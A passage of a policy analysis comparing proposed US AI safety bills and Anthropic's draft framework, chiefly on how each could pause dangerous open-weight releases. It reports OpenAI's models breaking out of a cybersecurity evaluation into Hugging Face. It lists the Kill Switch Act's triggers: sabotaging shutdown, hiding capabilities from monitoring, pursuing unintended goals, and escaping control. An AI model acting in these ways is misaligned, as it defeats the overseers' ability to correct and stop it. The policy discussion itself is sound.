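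Any of the four bills that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next one. Democrats take control of Congress that month, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two reasons for it: OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down Anthropic's models. The sponsors wanted the government to have clear authority to act in such cases.

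A print of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days before its introduction, might not cover either case. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
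- a system hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring or a shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

All four have to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models were in a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that this was structured testing, and the government would reply that it stopped being structured once the models left the test environment. The government's reading seems better, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. Clarifying this in the bill would still be safer than leaving it to a court.

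Anthropic's case involved no such incident, only a worry about what users might do with Fable 5. Under the bill's text, a dangerous ability is not enough to justify an order, although Lieu's office describes the bill as allowing one against a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill mentions a credible risk of an incident only in a separate passage on the shutdown capabilities that companies must maintain.

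Lab A's test result would therefore trigger nothing. If Lab A's model escaped and caused an incident, the Secretary could order "the covered entity at issue" to act, which means Lab A, so Lab B could go on with its release.

An order under the bill could require a covered company to stop running the model, cut off users or shut the model down completely. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but its request to the Secretary would not suspend the order. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for coverage, could owe a full year's revenue after 25 days.

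### Who the Kill Switch Act would miss

The bill covers a company only if it operates the system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue from the system. A developer that only posts weights offers no hosted service, and it may earn very little from the model. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

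The bill could restrict some large companies that want to publish weights and would be covered because of their hosted models. It would require each covered company to keep the technical ability to shut down its covered technology and, unlike SB 1047's final text, does not limit that duty to copies the developer controls. Read literally, this could stop a covered company from publishing the weights of any system that took over $100 million of computing to develop.

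The sponsors may not have intended this, and their press release does not mention open weights. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year and to consider how developers make their weights available. The department could use these updates to exempt published weights or to bring more open-weight developers under the law, so Congress would be leaving a large decision about open models to an agency rule.

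Almost all fine-tuners would fall below the revenue threshold, but a cloud company might not. One that earned $500 million a year from hosting a large open-weight model would be operating the system and offering it to others, so the Secretary could order the company to stop after an incident. The order would remove the easiest way to use the model but would not affect anyone who had already downloaded it.

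### Blocking and approval under the Commerce bills

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the revised FRONTIER Act in November. The bill now also covers catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It is the least prescriptive of the three Commerce bills. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to evaluate models.

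If Lab A reported its finding under this bill, the regulator could use its blocking power against Lab B only if it had some reason to think Lab B's model was dangerous. An independent evaluator might already have given it one. If not, the government would face the same evidence problem as in the 90-day order example.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would instead require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing one, again with independent organisations doing the verification. Schiff presented the bill as part of a larger AI safety package, according to a Targeted News Service copy of his news release. Lab B could not publish until the regulator approved its model, so after Lab A's finding the regulator could hold every application for a comparable model while it investigated.

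The approval requirement is the closest any of the bills comes to a triggered pause on new releases. The regulator would not need to discover Lab B's plans or issue an order before the upload. But approval is also the arrangement most likely to be a prior restraint if courts treat weights as speech. If the regulator could hold an application indefinitely, Lab B would make the argument that won in *Bernstein*. *Freedman*'s safeguards would help the act survive, but they would also limit how long the regulator could keep the whole industry waiting on one finding.

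Fine-tuned versions also complicate approval. If only original developers need approval, a fine-tuner could take an approved model, add a dangerous ability and post the result. Requiring approval for every new version would cover this case, but the regulator could never keep up. If one person could test a model in a day, testing the more than 200,000 text-generation models that Hugging Face held in July 2025 would take that person about 800 working years. A workable rule would probably require approval only for modified versions that exceeded a capability threshold.

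Chinese developers could ignore the approval requirement unless they wanted to do business in the United States.

### What the SAFE draft would do

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. The discussion draft came out on 2 December, according to a Targeted News Service copy of Beyer's news release.

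The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, internally or externally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

Embedded evaluators could solve much of the evidence problem in a pause. When Lab A reported its finding, the government would already have people inside Lab B who knew its model and could run the same test that week. The Secretary could then base an order on evidence about Lab B's own model, making it much easier to defend in court. The evaluators could also tell the Secretary which laboratories did not need an order.

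The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities or the inputs to development grow. Such limits could slow training months before a model was ready to release, whereas previous bills had mostly been about whether a finished model was safe to release. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

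These limits would do little about fine-tuning. A company might agree, for example, to use no more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP on its next model. A start-up fine-tuning published weights on 1 billion tokens would use less than 1/400,000 of that compute, and could still add a dangerous skill that the original model lacked.

Hashim and colleagues mainly criticize the draft for taking too long to have an effect. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law on 1 March 2027, they would start in September 2028. By AISI's estimate of the lag, that is at least twice the time open-weight models would need to catch up with the closed frontier of March 2027. During those 18 months, the Secretary might also have to issue emergency orders without evidence from embedded evaluators.

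### Whether the SAFE draft would end open release

Defenders of open models argue that the draft would end open release in the United States, because developers would need the government's permission to publish weights and would then be liable for whatever others made by fine-tuning them.

The first point is partly right. Hashim and colleagues describe a formal approval requirement in the MONITOR Act and a power to block releases in the SAFE draft. But for a developer, a rule against deploying a model until government evaluators have tested it against government standards may not be very different. New York and Illinois already treat publishing weights as deployment. If the federal law did the same, nobody covered by it could lawfully publish frontier weights before the tests.

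That would not end open release, because developers could still publish the weights of a model that passed. How many would pass depends on the standards. Evaluators should test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If they did, a model that was very good at hacking would fail, though the same model might pass as a closed product with monitoring and filters. The law would then stop the most dangerous open releases and allow the others. That is the reason to have such a bill, though people who think even the most dangerous models should be public will see it as a reason to oppose the bill.

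Liability worries open-weight developers more, and with better reason. A company that sells access to its model can pay claims out of its revenue, but one that gives the weights away may have no such income. Suppose strangers post 1,000 fine-tuned versions of its model, and one in a hundred causes $1 million of damage. If the original developer were liable for all of them, it would face $10 million in claims. It might decide publishing even a fairly safe model was not worth the risk.

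Much would depend on two phrases in Hashim and colleagues' summary, the first of which is "their models". A version that someone else has retrained may no longer be the original developer's model, and a court would need a rule for deciding when that happens. A computation threshold like SB 1047's would leave the original developer responsible for nearly all small changes, which is what open-weight developers fear.

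The second phrase is "unintended actions". It fits a household assistant that deletes somebody's files by mistake, but it fits much less well when a criminal retrains a model to attack hospitals, because the criminal intended the attack. If "unintended" means unintended by the user, the liability rule would not cover the misuse that matters most in a pause. If it means unintended by the developer, the rule would cover almost all misuse, and the critics would be right to expect fewer open releases.

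A fairer rule would make the original developer liable for harm it could have discovered by testing a fine-tuned copy before release, and the fine-tuner liable for harm its own training added. The developer would still have a strong reason to check how easily others could make its model dangerous, but it wouldn't be liable for new capabilities that someone else spent months training into the model.

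The sponsors' statements in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) came out on 19 November, before the draft text. Jacobs called the emergency power "targeted" and said it was for models that posed "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy said companies should show they had "done their homework" before their most powerful systems went into wide use. These are reasonable arguments for testing both open and closed models, but they don't answer the objection about open weights, because the sponsors didn't explain who should be responsible for a stranger's fine-tune. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the text, so they could add a rule for modified versions.

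### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026 Anthropic began promoting its Advanced AI Framework to federal and state lawmakers. A confidential draft bill based on it reached the press in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could use the bill to stop a company from releasing or using a model only if that model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

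Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models periodically. Laboratories could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. This reporting rule would be useful for a pause because the government would learn of a dangerous finding quickly, without relying on the laboratory to report it.

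The standard for blocking a model would be hard to meet with open weights, for much the same reason that Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case would be. Lab B's lawyers would argue that a catastrophe was possible but not imminent, and they might well win even if the model was as capable as Lab A's.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, then still unamended, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Hashim has a point about closed models, since the Commerce Department had shut down two of Anthropic's own in June without publicly showing any imminent risk on this scale. The comparison is less clear for open weights, because the department's existing power over publication is so doubtful that a narrow power written into law might be more useful, provided it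 did not stop the government from using its other powers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within days of the leak, Anthropic promised changes.

Anthropic's plan would apply only to developers above certain levels of revenue and spending, in order to spare small companies. But revenue is a poor measure of an open-weight model's danger, because a company can give away a very capable model and earn almost nothing from it. This problem is severe in the Kill Switch Act because its revenue test is compulsory.

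A spending test would cover more open-weight developers, especially if meeting either test were enough, but it could still miss an efficient developer. At the price implied by SB 1047's thresholds, DeepSeek-V3's final training run would have cost about $3.3 million. DeepSeek spent far more on staff, chips and failed experiments, so whether a law covered the company would depend on which costs counted. Distillation and fine-tuning can cost even less than such a training run.

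Company thresholds would leave out some of the developers that a pause on open weights most needs to cover. Adding a capability test would fix this. A small company could avoid the paperwork until it had a model that matched the best closed systems at hacking or biology, and would then have the same duties as everyone else before publishing it.

### State law under the federal bills

For most of 2026, a federal safety law looked likely to override state ones. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that appeared in early June, would have preempted certain state laws for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft's preemption clause targeted laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

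In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override so much state law. The head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the bill would turn the existing floor of state protection into a federal ceiling.

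Seven weeks later, representatives from both parties introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier models as the original FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill aims to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

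By December the position had changed, and none of the three Commerce bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs described the SAFE draft as "a floor – not a ceiling". The change may have lost the bills some Republican support. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, had not signed on to Trahan's revised version, although she said they were still talking. The Kill Switch Act has no general clause on state AI laws either. It would only keep private information that companies submit from being released under state public records laws.

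A federal floor matters for a pause because a state might act first. Hashim and colleagues report that California officials made proposals in November that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. Many of the leading American laboratories are based in California, so a state order could cover many of the most advanced closed models before Congress acts. It could also stop a Californian company from uploading new weights. But the state would have to defend the order under the First Amendment, as the federal government would, and the next capable open-weight model might come from a company outside California, such as one in Seattle or Beijing.
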